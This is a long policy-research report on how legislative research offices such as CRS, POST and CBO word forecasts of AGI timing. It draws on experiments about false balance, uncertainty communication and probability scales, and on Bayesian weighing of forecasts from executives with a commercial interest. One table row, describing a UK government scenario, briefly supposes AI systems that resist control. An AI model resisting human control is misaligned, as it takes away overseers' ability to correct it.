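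Baroness Harding offered the most developed case for acting without a date for AGI's arrival. In 1982 the British government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead an inquiry into human fertilisation and embryology. Her committee proposed that scientists should not experiment on embryos beyond 14 days, when they could keep one alive for only about two days. The rule lasted for 40 years, and it was useful however long scientists took to reach the limit. Harding wanted a similar commission on AI. Clement-Jones said that a Lords committee had recommended Warnock's approach for AI eight years earlier, without success.

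Company forecasts sometimes persuaded members, even with the company's name attached. In a debate on 4 June, a peer who was apparently Lord Tarassenko said "We cannot wait", according to Westminster Brief. He cited Anthropic's prediction of a better than 50% chance that AI would be improving itself by 2028, and wanted to put the AI Security Institute on a statutory footing before then. He did not mention that Anthropic had an interest in the forecast. At least five speakers in the debate also mentioned Anthropic's Claude Mythos, an existing model with advanced hacking abilities, though they drew different lessons from it.

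Uncertainty can also be a reason to fund more research. At a roundtable for members of Congress in spring 2026, described by Rep. Min's office, the think-tank founder Robert Atkinson said of AI, "I don't think it's going to kill us", but he still wanted the federal government to fund safety research seriously. Mollick gave the human rights committee similar advice. Asked to rate his concern about superintelligence from one to ten, he said four or five, while Yampolskiy said eleven. Mollick then told members not to let his lower rating discourage them from "listening to the 11s".

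### Where the two arguments conflict

The amplification and discounting arguments conflict when they imply opposite effects on the same reader of the same sentence. Suppose CRS reports that the head of Anthropic thinks powerful AI could be one or two years away. Under the amplification argument, the reader gives the forecast more credit because CRS printed it, while under the discounting argument, the reader gives it less because a company made it. Both effects may occur at once, but overall the reader's estimate can only rise, fall or stay the same.

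The two groups of critics also want changes with opposing effects. Those who fear that neutral wording amplifies extreme forecasts want analysts to state each speaker's financial interest. The critics who fear that readers already discount these forecasts worry that this disclosure would lead readers to dismiss the speaker, and would want the analyst to add that some people without such an interest agree.

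Some of the apparent conflict comes from measuring against different starting points. Suppose a member who has never thought about AGI would put the chance of it by 2030 at 2%, then raises that to 10% after reading that "some experts" expect it by then. The forecast has become more credible to the member, as the first group predicts. The member's estimate is still too low if the evidence supports 25%, as the second group complains, but it is now too high if the evidence supports 5%. The critics could agree about the sentence's effect and still disagree about whether it did harm, because they disagree about AGI.

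Each argument could also be right about different wordings. Unnamed "experts" and a specific year probably make a forecast more believable, while a company's name, the word "theoretical" and the absence of a date probably make it less so. When ministers gave a date in the Lords, their answers mostly had the first set of features. CRS and POST papers mostly have the second.

Readers also differ. A member who trusts POST and knows little about AI may take any forecast in its briefing seriously, while one who distrusts technology companies may stop reading when a company is named. Members also have their own aims. On 3 February, Berger took an early date from Leong's answer, and Ranger countered with a later one. If neutral wording makes extreme forecasts more credible to some readers and less credible to others, a study that measured only the average could find no effect.

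## What experiments show about how readers take such wording

Psychologists and communication researchers have tested parts of this dispute, mostly with texts about climate change, vaccines, unemployment and films. They usually write several versions of a short text, give each reader one at random, and ask everyone the same questions afterwards. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference in the answers should come from the wording.

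Many of these researchers report the size of a difference as Cohen's d, the gap between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much answers vary. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

### Two quotations beside a count of experts

*Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) is a demanding test of whether balance misleads people, because every participant saw exactly how many experts held each view. Some also read one comment from each side, and Koehler told them how he had chosen the comments. The comments gave readers who used the counts properly no reason to change their judgment of expert opinion.

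In the first set of experiments, the experts were film critics. American participants, recruited online, saw how many positive, mixed and negative reviews each of ten unnamed films had received, and estimated its overall score out of 100. Critics had largely praised five of the films and were divided or lukewarm about the rest. Some participants also read an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative. Koehler ran this three times, with 195, 300 and 301 people. Each time, participants who read the opposing excerpts distinguished less sharply between the well-reviewed films and the others than those who saw only the counts, with effect sizes (d) of 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59.

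The excerpts lowered the average estimate for the good films by a modest 1.6 to 4.9 points out of 100. The effect was largest in the third run, where Koehler had people rate each excerpt first to make sure they read it. He thinks quotations might have a stronger effect in ordinary reading, where they attract more attention than a background statement about what most experts think.

The excerpts changed people's impression of the critics as a group much more. In the third run, people who had read opposing excerpts rated the critics' agreement at 2.53 on average, about one standard deviation below the 3.63 average among those who saw only the counts. People who had read two moderate excerpts rated it at 4.48. So the choice of quotations can make a field look more divided or more united. A briefing that quoted Dario Amodei and Yann LeCun would probably make AI researchers seem further apart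 than one that quoted two people who both expect AGI in the 2040s.

Koehler then ran a study on economic policy, using responses from a real panel of leading American economists. He gave each of 402 participants one statement and the percentages of economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain.

| Statement | Agreed | Uncertain | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% |
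| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Information technology and automation are a central reason why median wages have stagnated | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

Adding a comment from each side made the economists seem to agree less on the first two statements but made little difference on the last two. The pattern was statistically clear but accounted for only about 3% of the variation in people's answers.

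Researchers' opinions on the date of AGI look more like the divided opinions in the automation row than the lopsided ones in the carbon tax row, so quoting one person from each side would probably not mislead readers much. It could mislead them more on narrower questions. In the 2025 panel survey, 76% doubted scaling, which falls between Koehler's lopsided statements and his divided ones. A briefing that quoted one person from each side would probably make the doubters look less numerous than they are, though Koehler tested no statements in that range.

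The same distortion can help either extreme. If CRS quoted one person who expects AGI in two years and another who thinks it impossible, both views would look more typical than they are, since the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey was far from either. The amplification critics expect the early forecast to gain credibility this way, but the view that AGI is impossible would gain it too, which is closer to what the discounting critics fear.

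Koehler also asked whether the economists agreed enough for the government to base policy on their opinion. On the two statements with strong agreement, the opposing comments made people less likely to think so. This fits the discounting argument, because a legislator who underestimates the agreement may decide to wait. The order of the comments also affected the ratings. On a five-point scale, people averaged 3.25 when the expert who agreed with the statement came first and 2.87 when the expert who disagreed did. Most briefings have to put one camp first, and an author may not think much about which.

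### Whether a count or a summary repairs the impression

Critics of false balance usually want writers to report the weight of evidence, that is, where most experts stand and why. The BBC, which also has a duty of impartiality, adopted this advice after a 2011 review suggested that some of its science coverage showed false balance. Koehler's results show that the advice may not be enough, because his participants were told exactly where the experts stood and the comments still affected them.

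Imundo and Rapp (2021) got a more encouraging result on climate change in *When fairness is flawed*. In three experiments, people read arguments against the scientific consensus, either alone or paired with the consensus view. The arguments lowered readers' estimates of how far experts agree, even when paired with the consensus view. But when people then read a statement about the weight of evidence, the drop disappeared, and some of their beliefs and perceptions moved closer to the evidence than before.

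The two findings are compatible. Koehler compared people who saw only the count with people who also saw two comments, so he measured the harm the comments did despite the count, not how much the count reduced it. He also cites earlier studies, on subjects including the false claim that vaccines cause autism, in which information about the weight of evidence reduced the effect of balanced coverage. Such information probably prevents much of the harm, at least on subjects where nearly all experts agree.

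Precise statements seem to work better than loose ones. Climate Access' *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement* summarises two experiments by researchers at George Mason, Ohio State and Yale, who found that giving the percentage of scientists who agree about climate change worked better than describing the agreement in words. Asking people to guess the percentage first also helped. Koehler describes another study in which a phrase such as "one of the few who disagrees" did not fully remove the effect of a dissenter's comment. In the House of Lords, Lord Ranger and Lord Leong used similarly loose phrases, "most experts" and "some experts" respectively.

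A vaccine study that Koehler cites found that a photograph of one or more scientists beside the numbers also helped, but this finding is of little use to POST.

The climate studies had a very large majority to report. An accurate statement about AGI would be more complicated, perhaps that three-quarters of one group doubted a particular method and that expert forecasts of the date were spread over decades. It would correct the impression that the two camps on scaling are equal, but it could not settle the question of timing for readers the way a 97% figure can on climate change.

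### Reading that experts disagree

POST's explainer said that opinions vary on the date of AGI, rather than quoting an expert from each side. Researchers have also studied statements like this, and the results mostly support the discounting argument.

Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, surveyed 1,000 Americans and varied what they read about scientific opinion on an environmental problem. Reading about even a small minority of sceptics made people doubt that the problem existed and reduced their support for tackling it. Support was highest among people who read nothing about the scientific debate, so Aklin and Urpelainen concluded that the public assumes scientists agree unless told otherwise. They argue that a growing consensus will not raise support until the sceptics are almost silent.

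If readers react to AGI in the same way, "experts disagree" would make the case for preparing seem weaker, even when most experts think preparation is sensible. But the result may not transfer well, because the Americans in the survey assumed that experts agreed until they were told of dissent. Few members of Congress in late 2026 can think that everyone agrees about AGI, so the same sentence should affect them less.

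Reviews of many experiments find effects in the same direction as Aklin and Urpelainen, though smaller than their conclusions might suggest. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, sorted 48 experiments by the kind of uncertainty that readers saw: gaps in knowledge, error ranges and probabilities, the provisional nature of all science, and disagreement among experts. Most of the harmful effects, such as lower credibility and weaker belief, came from experiments on disagreement, and disagreement never had a positive effect. Error ranges and probabilities had a positive effect or none.

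A later, more quantitative summary partly contradicts them. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) pooled results from 43 articles in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*. Reports of disagreement made a subject seem more uncertain (d = 0.41) and made attitudes slightly more negative (d = −0.12). Error ranges also made attitudes more negative (d = −0.15), although only three studies measured this. Neither disagreement nor error ranges significantly changed how credible readers found the information or its source, while admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility (d = 0.09). None of the three kinds of uncertainty significantly changed what people said they intended to do.

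The last finding is a problem for both groups of critics, who care about votes and budgets, because it suggests that changing how uncertain something feels may not change behaviour much. Still, intentions reported in surveys about climate change or nanotechnology are a weak guide to how a member will vote on a bill.

*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, describes work in which readers learned either that half of experts saw a link between aluminium and Alzheimer's disease and half denied it, or that all the experts agreed the matter was uncertain. Sources tended to lose credibility in the first case compared with the second. A sentence such as "forecasters broadly agree that the date is very uncertain, though a few are confident" describes much the same facts as "experts disagree", but may reduce readers' trust in the experts less.

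The review also covers studies of whether trust depends on who discloses the uncertainty. In one, people trusted scientists and journalists more when the scientists themselves disclosed the limits of their research than when other experts raised them. Another, about trust in the medical profession, found the reverse. If the first result held for AI, an analyst who printed Amodei's own hedge that powerful AI could take considerably longer would make Amodei more believable, while quoting LeCun to make the same point would make Amodei less believable. The analyst would then be amplifying Amodei's forecast by quoting him accurately, which would be hard to object to.

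Conflicting information did not always make readers less certain. In one experiment that Koehler cites, a disagreeing expert's comment had no reliable effect on how certain a scientific finding seemed, although references to studies with opposite results did. In another, a pair of conflicting articles made readers less certain about one issue and more certain about a second.

### Numbers, ranges and words

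The offices rarely give numerical estimates for AGI, perhaps partly because they fear losing credibility. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust. Four were online experiments with 4,249 people in total, and the fifth ran on the BBC News website with 1,531.

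In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the United Kingdom, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. One version of the unemployment text gave only an estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work. Another added a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third said instead that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table gives the average ratings across all three topics. A higher number means more of the quality in the column heading.

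| Version | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and a verbal caveat | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made the number seem less certain, but the small fall in trust was not statistically significant. The verbal caveat lowered trust in the number (d = 0.75) and in the writers (d = 0.28). When van der Bles and colleagues repeated the experiment with unemployment alone, trust in the number followed the same pattern, but the caveat no longer reduced trust in the writers.

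In that second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues also varied how much uncertainty they reported, halving or doubling the range and replacing "somewhat" with "slightly" or "a lot". This barely changed how uncertain readers thought the figure was. The researchers suspect that people could not tell, without context, whether a range was wide or narrow. A legislator who reads that AGI might come between 2039 and 2065 could have the same trouble, and would need to know how that range compares with other forecasts, or with the same forecasters' ranges a few years earlier.

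Larger studies during the pandemic found much the same. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues surveyed 10,519 people about COVID-19 statistics for *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023). Adding a range may have made the number seem slightly less trustworthy but did not affect trust in its source. According to Scimex's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics*, saying only that the number could be higher or lower reduced trust in the source, and the researchers recommended using numbers where possible.

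This is the best evidence that the vague style is riskier for an office than it looks. But in these experiments the vague caveat came attached to a figure, and the offices usually print no figure for AGI, so there is nothing for the caveat to undermine. The evidence supports giving a range, and not just a "could", when an office does print an estimate.

Unemployment and COVID-19 statistics also describe the present, while AGI forecasts concern the future. Van der Bles and colleagues distinguish between uncertainty about the present and about the future. They note that people generally dislike uncertainty when making decisions about the future, and that readers differ widely in how they interpret words such as "likely" and "unlikely". Two legislators who read that AGI is "unlikely" before 2035 could infer quite different probabilities without realizing it.

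Numbers don't remove this problem entirely, because a range doesn't show which of its values are more likely. One reader might treat every year between 2030 and 2060 as equally probable, while another might assume that the middle is the best guess. Van der Bles and colleagues cite a study in which people's opinions about climate change or American gun laws influenced how they assumed likelihood was spread across such ranges. This suggests that someone already worried about AGI might read "2030 to 2060" as a warning about 2030, while someone who thinks it hype might read it as "2060, if ever". An office can reduce such differences in interpretation by giving a middle date and the chance on each side of it, as the Forecasting Research Institute did.

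The newest summary, *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), combined 28 studies and found that stating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source, and 23 of them showed none. The result was the same for the seven studies without major design flaws. But most of the studies used an invented organisation as the source, so participants had no history with it. The result may not apply to CRS, which has a century-old reputation and whose readers include people who decide its budget.

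*When evidence changes*, by Dries, McDowell and colleagues, reports a related experiment in which 800 people read a fictitious announcement from a public health authority that a new COVID-19 vaccine had no link with heart inflammation. Only some versions admitted uncertainty. When the finding later changed, the authority lost less trust if it had admitted uncertainty. An office that printed "2050, with a wide range on either side" might therefore lose less trust than its managers fear if artificial general intelligence arrived in 2035. A vaccine safety finding is not a long-range forecast, but in both cases a public body has to explain why it has changed its mind.

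### Who made the forecast, and how often readers meet it

The amplification critics most want a speaker's interest to be disclosed, but disclosure depends on readers using what they know about the speaker, and they don't always do so. Koehler describes a classic experiment in which people watched an interview with a sadistic prison guard. Some knew that the researchers had picked him because he was unusually cruel, yet they still drew conclusions about prison guards in general. Readers of a briefing may likewise know that the head of an AI company is an unusual expert and still treat his view as typical of what experts think.

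Imundo and Rapp found something similar on climate change. Arguments against the consensus lowered readers' estimates of expert agreement regardless of the speaker's expertise. This favours amplification, since it suggests that labelling the speaker does not cancel the claim's effect. However, AI executives have plenty of expertise, and the proposed disclosure concerns their financial interest instead.

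Repetition can also make a claim seem more credible. In four experiments reported in *The Illusion of Consensus*, people were as confident in a conclusion when several reports drew on one source as when the reports drew on independent sources. Forecasts of AGI are repeated in this way. The European Commission's claim about human reasoning, for example, went back to three company leaders. A member of the Lords who reads "2030" in a campaigner's briefing, a newspaper and a minister's answer may count three sources when all three are repeating one chief executive's forecast. An analyst can help by stating where a forecast began, which takes a few words and requires no judgement about whether the forecast is right.

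A message from a distrusted source may also become more persuasive over time, because people remember the claim after they stop connecting it with the source. Psychologists call this the "sleeper effect". If it happened with AGI forecasts, both arguments could be right about the same reader. A member might discount an executive's date when reading the briefing and repeat it as common knowledge six months later. Experiments such as Koehler's, which question people right after they read a text, cannot detect this.

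### From these readers to legislators

Koehler's participants were paid 25 cents for about five minutes online. Legislators have more at stake, have staff who read for them, and can call the analyst with questions. They also have less time for any one page than the experiments allowed, and must have opinions on many subjects besides AGI. It isn't obvious whether these differences would make the effects larger or smaller.

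Koehler chose unnamed films and technical economic questions so that participants' own opinions would not get in the way. He suggested that people with strong views might find it easier to dismiss an expert they disagree with, especially one in a small minority. His caution applies strongly to politicians. A neutral sentence may change little for someone like Lord Fairfax, who had already decided that superintelligence might come by 2030. Members without a view, who are probably the majority, are more like the people in the experiments.

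The evidence on prior beliefs is mixed. Van der Bles and colleagues found that people's existing opinions affected how far they trusted a figure but not how they reacted to the uncertainty around it. If so, an office that serves every party should lose no more trust on one side of the chamber than on the other when it gives a range. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, expected that admitting uncertainty would reduce trust in evidence more the better it fitted people's beliefs. On this view, a member who is sure that AGI is near would think less of CRS for hedging an early date, and a sceptic would think less of it for hedging a late one.

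Readers' knowledge of the subject may matter too. Strydhorst and Landrum (2026), in *Too sure or not sure enough?*, showed Americans journalism that presented brain imaging as either full of uncertainty or close to a breakthrough. They concluded that trust may depend on whether scientists express as much uncertainty as a knowledgeable audience will tolerate. A select committee that has heard months of evidence on AI could find "experts disagree" evasive, while a new member might find it reassuringly honest.

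The experiments suggest that the sentences that started the argument would affect readers differently. Gajjar's "varying opinions on if, how and when" reports disagreement without numbers, the kind of wording that had the worst effects in the reviews. It should make AGI seem more uncertain and perhaps weaken the case for acting, as the discounting critics say. Leong's "some experts believe that AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030" gives one camp's date, but doesn't give the number of experts in that camp or any competing date. The results on contrarian arguments and repeated sources suggest that this wording would make an early date look more widely held than it is, as the amplification critics say.

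Those predictions come from experiments with texts on climate, film, unemployment and vaccines. None of the texts contained a forecast of AGI, and the readers were not working from a CRS report or a POSTnote. The closest was Koehler's statement about automation and wages. Economists were divided on it, and the quotations made little difference.

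## Whether a neutral office may weigh forecasts and give probabilities

An office can be neutral in two ways. It is neutral between parties if it would write the same sentence whichever party gained from it, and neutral between claims if it declines to say which competing claim has better support. A judge must be neutral between the people in court but must weigh their accounts of what happened to reach a ruling. Louis Fisher thought CRS owed Congress neutrality between parties, while his managers also wanted neutrality between claims.

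The mandates mostly require neutrality between political parties, not between claims. The law that bars CRS from partisan bias also directs it to appraise proposals, which it cannot do while treating every claim alike. GAO's auditors must judge whether testimony is reliable. POST comes closest to neutrality between claims because it publishes no conclusions of its own, though the handbook behind its methods lets researchers judge how likely an event is.

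Weighing a claim is hardest to separate from taking a side when one party has adopted the claim as its own, as happened with climate change in the United States. No party has yet done this with a forecast of AGI. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, have both taken early dates or severe risks seriously, and peers from several benches in the House of Lords have expressed alarm. That could change, since many Republicans now doubt the motives of AI executives. An office that settled how it weighs forecasts before then could later show that it had not chosen its method to suit a party.

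### The Congressional Budget Office

Congress created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1974 to avoid depending on the President's budget estimates. CBO is nonpartisan and, like CRS, recommends no policies, yet it publishes dated forecasts every year with ranges around them. *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) gave roughly a two-thirds chance that the economy would grow by between 0.5% and 3.9% in 2026, and the same chance that unemployment would be between 3.9% and 5.4%. One of its ranges runs to 2036. CBO also sets its central forecasts beside those of the Federal Reserve and two regular surveys of professional economists, so members can see whether its forecasts differ much from theirs.

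CBO has also estimated AI's effect on productivity. Its earlier report, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy*, described the direction, size and timing of AI's effects on the federal budget as uncertain. In February 2026, CBO (2026) cited the wider use of generative AI as a reason to expect faster productivity growth in later years. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) reports that CBO expects AI to add 0.1 percentage points a year over the coming decade to growth in total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) in nonfarm businesses. That would raise productivity by about 1% by 2036.

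The figure displeased people on both sides. The reporters Lawder and Cowan wrote that so small a boost undercut the Trump administration's case for lower interest rates, which relied on AI raising productivity. The economist Philip Luck argued in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, that CBO should not have counted on AI at all yet. Luck attributes the recent rise in productivity mainly to firms shedding workers they had kept on during the pandemic. He estimates that if all of that gain proved temporary, the government would borrow about $2.2 trillion more over ten years.

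The evidence so far gives Luck some support. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on overall productivity still appears small. But most of his $2.2 trillion has little to do with CBO's AI assumption. He cites CBO's rule that a lasting change of 0.1 percentage points in productivity growth moves ten-year deficits by about $300 billion. That is about a seventh of his total, and about 1% of the $24.4 trillion that CBO expects the government to borrow from 2027 to 2036.

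Because CBO published its assumption as a number, Luck and the administration's supporters could both say what they thought was wrong with it and how much that mattered. Readers can't criticize a phrase like "varying opinions on if, how and when" in the same way.

CBO is an imperfect precedent for forecasting AGI. It assumed a modest gain from tools that firms already use, and according to Dynan and colleagues it has published no figure for AI's effect after the first decade. It also works from long series of economic data. Congress cannot write a budget without some estimate of growth, so members who dislike CBO's figure still need one from somebody, whereas no procedure in Congress depends on having a date for AGI.

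### Fixed words for probability

Intelligence agencies have faced a problem closer to forecasting AGI, because they forecast events that have no long run of data behind them. In 1951 American analysts told policymakers that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Kent (1964) recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the colleagues who had agreed on this phrase had in mind probabilities of an attack ranging from 20 to 80 percent.

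Kent accepted that the answer might have been unknowable, because the Soviet leaders might not have decided yet. He still thought the analysts had a duty to "decide how likely or unlikely an attack might be" and then find words that conveyed exactly that. The same reasoning applies to AGI, whose date depends partly on decisions that companies and governments have not yet made.

Congress later wrote a version of Kent's view into law. The National Intelligence University recounts that the October 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraqi weapons used confidence language without explaining it, and that a 2004 act then required a review of whether intelligence products "properly caveat and express uncertainties or confidence in analytic judgments". According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the act also requires the products to be objective and "independent of political considerations".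 Congress therefore asked these analysts to judge claims while staying neutral between parties, in the same year that CRS managers admonished Fisher for judging claims about Iraqi weapons.

ODNI's *Analytic Standards*, usually called Directive 203, puts the law into practice. It sets seven bands of probability, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%), which are listed in *C009 — ICD 203 Seven-Point Probability Scale* (2026). British intelligence analysts use a "probability yardstick" that also has seven terms but leaves gaps between the bands, to avoid arguments over whether a chance is 19% or 21%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses its own scale with overlapping bands. The table shows the middle terms of each scale.

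| US Directive 203 | UK yardstick | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40–50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
| Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |

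These scales describe the same AGI forecast in different words. The median answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, half the 80% chance that it comes this century. An American intelligence analyst would have to call that "unlikely", a British one would call it a "realistic possibility", and an IPCC author would write "about as likely as not". A member of Parliament would probably react quite differently to "unlikely" than to "realistic possibility". An office that adopted one of these scales would therefore need to print the number beside the word, particularly since readers interpret such words differently.

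The IPCC also rates its confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, based on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. Directive 203 likewise has analysts state and explain their confidence. A confidence rating would be useful for AGI forecasts. An analyst could write that AGI by 2030 is unlikely but that confidence in this estimate is low, because surveys conflict and their results have changed a lot in a few years. Readers would learn what the evidence suggests and that next year's estimate might be quite different.

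An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argued that intelligence analysts rarely use the probability scale and called it "restrictive and cumbersome". Its author had sat through debates over "likely" versus "very likely" that made no difference to the customer. Intelligence analysts also have an advantage over CRS, whose reports are public from the start. They usually write in secret, so an opponent can seldom quote their mistaken forecasts.

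### Fusion power and quantum computers

GAO and POST already give dates for other technologies whose arrival experts dispute. In its 2023 technology assessment of fusion energy, GAO reported that stakeholders' projections for commercial fusion power ranged from 10 years to several decades. As in the AGI passages, the views are not weighed, but a member can still learn from the range that hardly anybody expects fusion power within a few years. POST's AGI passage gave no such lower limit.

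POST went further on quantum computers, which may one day break the encryption that protects bank transfers and other data. In a 2025 briefing, POST wrote that current methods might not be secure against them, "perhaps within the next 10 years". It added that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had recommended that organisations start moving to new methods now. A reader might take "perhaps" to mean 10% or 50%. But the date still gives organisations a reason to act early, because replacing the encryption in a large organisation takes time.

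POST has also raised the question of timing in briefings on quantum technology. Its 2017 briefing covered "timescales to commercialisation", according to the Quantum Communications Hub's *Quantum Technologies POSTnote* (2017). POST introduces a more recent one, on quantum computers and digital security, with the question "when will they arrive?"

Fusion and quantum computing are easier to forecast dates for than AGI in one respect. It will be clear whether a power station sells electricity or a computer breaks a given code, but people will argue over whether a system counts as AGI even after it exists. That is a good reason for an analyst to forecast a date for a narrower event, such as AI doing most of a software team's work without supervision. It does not explain why POST would print "within the next 10 years" for one uncertain technology and no year for the other.

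### Scenarios without likelihoods

In *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026), the UK Government Office for Science describes five versions of 2030 that departments can use to test their policies. It calls them tools and "not predictions".

| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | Jobs and the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Beats people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Little growth from AI; job losses in certain roles |
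| Open Frontier | Beats people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Modest growth; considerable job losses |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | A boom, with many new jobs |
| Transformation Economy | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Large job losses; profits go mostly overseas |
| Take-Off | Beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Strong growth, widespread job losses and severe risks from systems that resist control |

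If AGI means matching people at most cognitive tasks, three of the five scenarios contain AGI by 2030, and Take-Off contains superintelligence. This does not mean that the government thinks AGI by 2030 has a 60% chance. GO-Science chose its first set of scenarios, in 2023, for contrast rather than likelihood. Staff combined the extreme outcomes of five uncertainties, such as how fast AI improves and how far nations cooperate, which gave 32 combinations. They removed the incoherent ones to leave 13, and experts then voted for the five that were most diverse and informative, so a likely but dull future could easily have been left out.

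GO-Science treats the likelihood of each scenario as outside the scope of its work, arguing that deep uncertainty, unlike risk, "cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities". Kent would have disagreed, and GO-Science does not entirely follow this rule. It states that AI capabilities will continue to increase, and that by 2030 systems "will likely" work more autonomously. Even its lowest capability score represents AI substantially better than today's, so it has judged a complete halt in progress too improbable to include.

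Douglas Elmendorf, who led CBO from 2009 to 2015 according to The Center Square, also declined to give probabilities for AI. He, Dynan and Sheiner built four scenarios for AI's effect on the federal budget. In the mildest, AI adds 0.5 points a year to productivity growth and everyone's income rises in proportion. Federal debt after 30 years would be lower than CBO projects by 39% of GDP, which cancels about half of the expected rise. In the harshest, millions leave work and all the extra income goes to rich owners of capital. The three economists wrote that assigning probabilities to the scenarios seemed "exceedingly difficult", and they recommended looking for policies that would work in several of them.

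That advice works well for cheap measures, such as collecting better data on job losses, but less well for expensive ones. A large permanent fund for displaced workers would be essential in Transformation Economy and mostly idle in Slow Burn, so members who vote on its size must guess how likely each future is, whether or not an analyst helps them. CBO offers both kinds of information. It publishes a central forecast with ranges, and its *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* presents four less favourable cases, which would add between $166 billion and $379 billion to deficits from 2027 to 2036.

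### How far an interested forecast should move a reader

If an office weighed forecasts, it would have to decide how to treat those from company leaders. The hypothetical senator with a 20% estimate changed it much less in response to a chief executive's forecast than to the same forecast from someone with no commercial interest. The calculation shows what an analyst would need to know to weigh such forecasts.

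A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by the probability of the statement if AGI is coming, divided by its probability if AGI is not. The executive would say "soon" with probability 0.95 if AGI is coming and 0.80 if it is not, a ratio of about 1.2, so the odds become 1.2 to 4, or about 23%. The disinterested speaker's probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, a ratio of 3, so the odds become 3 to 4, or about 43%. The size of the update depends on this ratio, not on how often the speaker says "soon" when AGI is coming alone.

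The next table applies the same invented probabilities to three senators who start with different views. Its last column shows what should happen if the executive says that AGI is *not* coming soon.

| Chance of AGI by 2030 before hearing anyone | After an executive says "soon" | After a disinterested speaker says "soon" | After an executive says "not soon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 14% | 1% |
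| 20% | 23% | 43% | 6% |
| 50% | 54% | 75% | 20% |

An executive's prediction that AGI will arrive soon should barely change anyone's estimate. A prediction that it won't should change estimates a lot, because a company leader who expected AGI soon would almost never say otherwise and would lose by doing so. Analysts should therefore pay special attention when executives push their dates back. Doubters can have a stake too, so Yann LeCun's prediction that language models will fall short is weaker evidence than the same prediction from someone without a rival company.

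Forecasts from more executives add evidence only if the executives judge independently. If three of them said "soon" and each had reached that view alone, the senator who started at 20% should move to about 30%. If two were repeating the third, the senator should stay at 23%.

### The objection that such numbers are political

An analyst who writes 0.80 in this calculation is estimating how often a named person would make a false forecast, which nobody can measure. Someone who trusted the executive more might write 0.50, and a senator who started at 20% would then end at 32%. Someone who thought the executive would say "soon" whatever the truth would leave the senator at 20%. An unelected official would be choosing between these figures, and the choice could affect a company's funding or a bill's chances. Critics can fairly say that this presents a political judgment as arithmetic, and the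 charge would do most damage to an office whose budget depends on both parties' goodwill.

One reply is that leaving the number out is also a choice with consequences. Luck says CBO first added a productivity adjustment for AI to its baseline in February 2026. Earlier baselines in effect assumed that AI would add nothing to the existing trend, which was not a neutral position. CRS's sentence that general AI "may never" exist also leans one way, without any calculation. If a member is going to act on an implied estimate, stating it at least lets others check it.

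An office also does not need to publish a guess about anyone's honesty. The senators in the table disagree about the chance of AGI, but they could all accept the same account of how strong the executive's evidence is. To give them that account, an analyst can document what the executive stands to gain, how the executive's earlier forecasts turned out, whether the predicted date has changed, and whether people with no stake agree. Members can then decide for themselves how much to discount the forecast.

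Selecting the facts also takes judgement, which weakens this answer. An analyst could list every deadline Elon Musk has missed and leave out Demis Hassabis's accurate forecast about the Millennium problems. The best protection is to publish a written method before anyone knows whom it will embarrass, and to apply it to every speaker, including doubters. POST's outside reviewers already look for impartiality, so they could check for this at no extra cost. Determined critics would still object, as opponents of the Office of Technology Assessment did when they called its outside reviewers unsympathetic.

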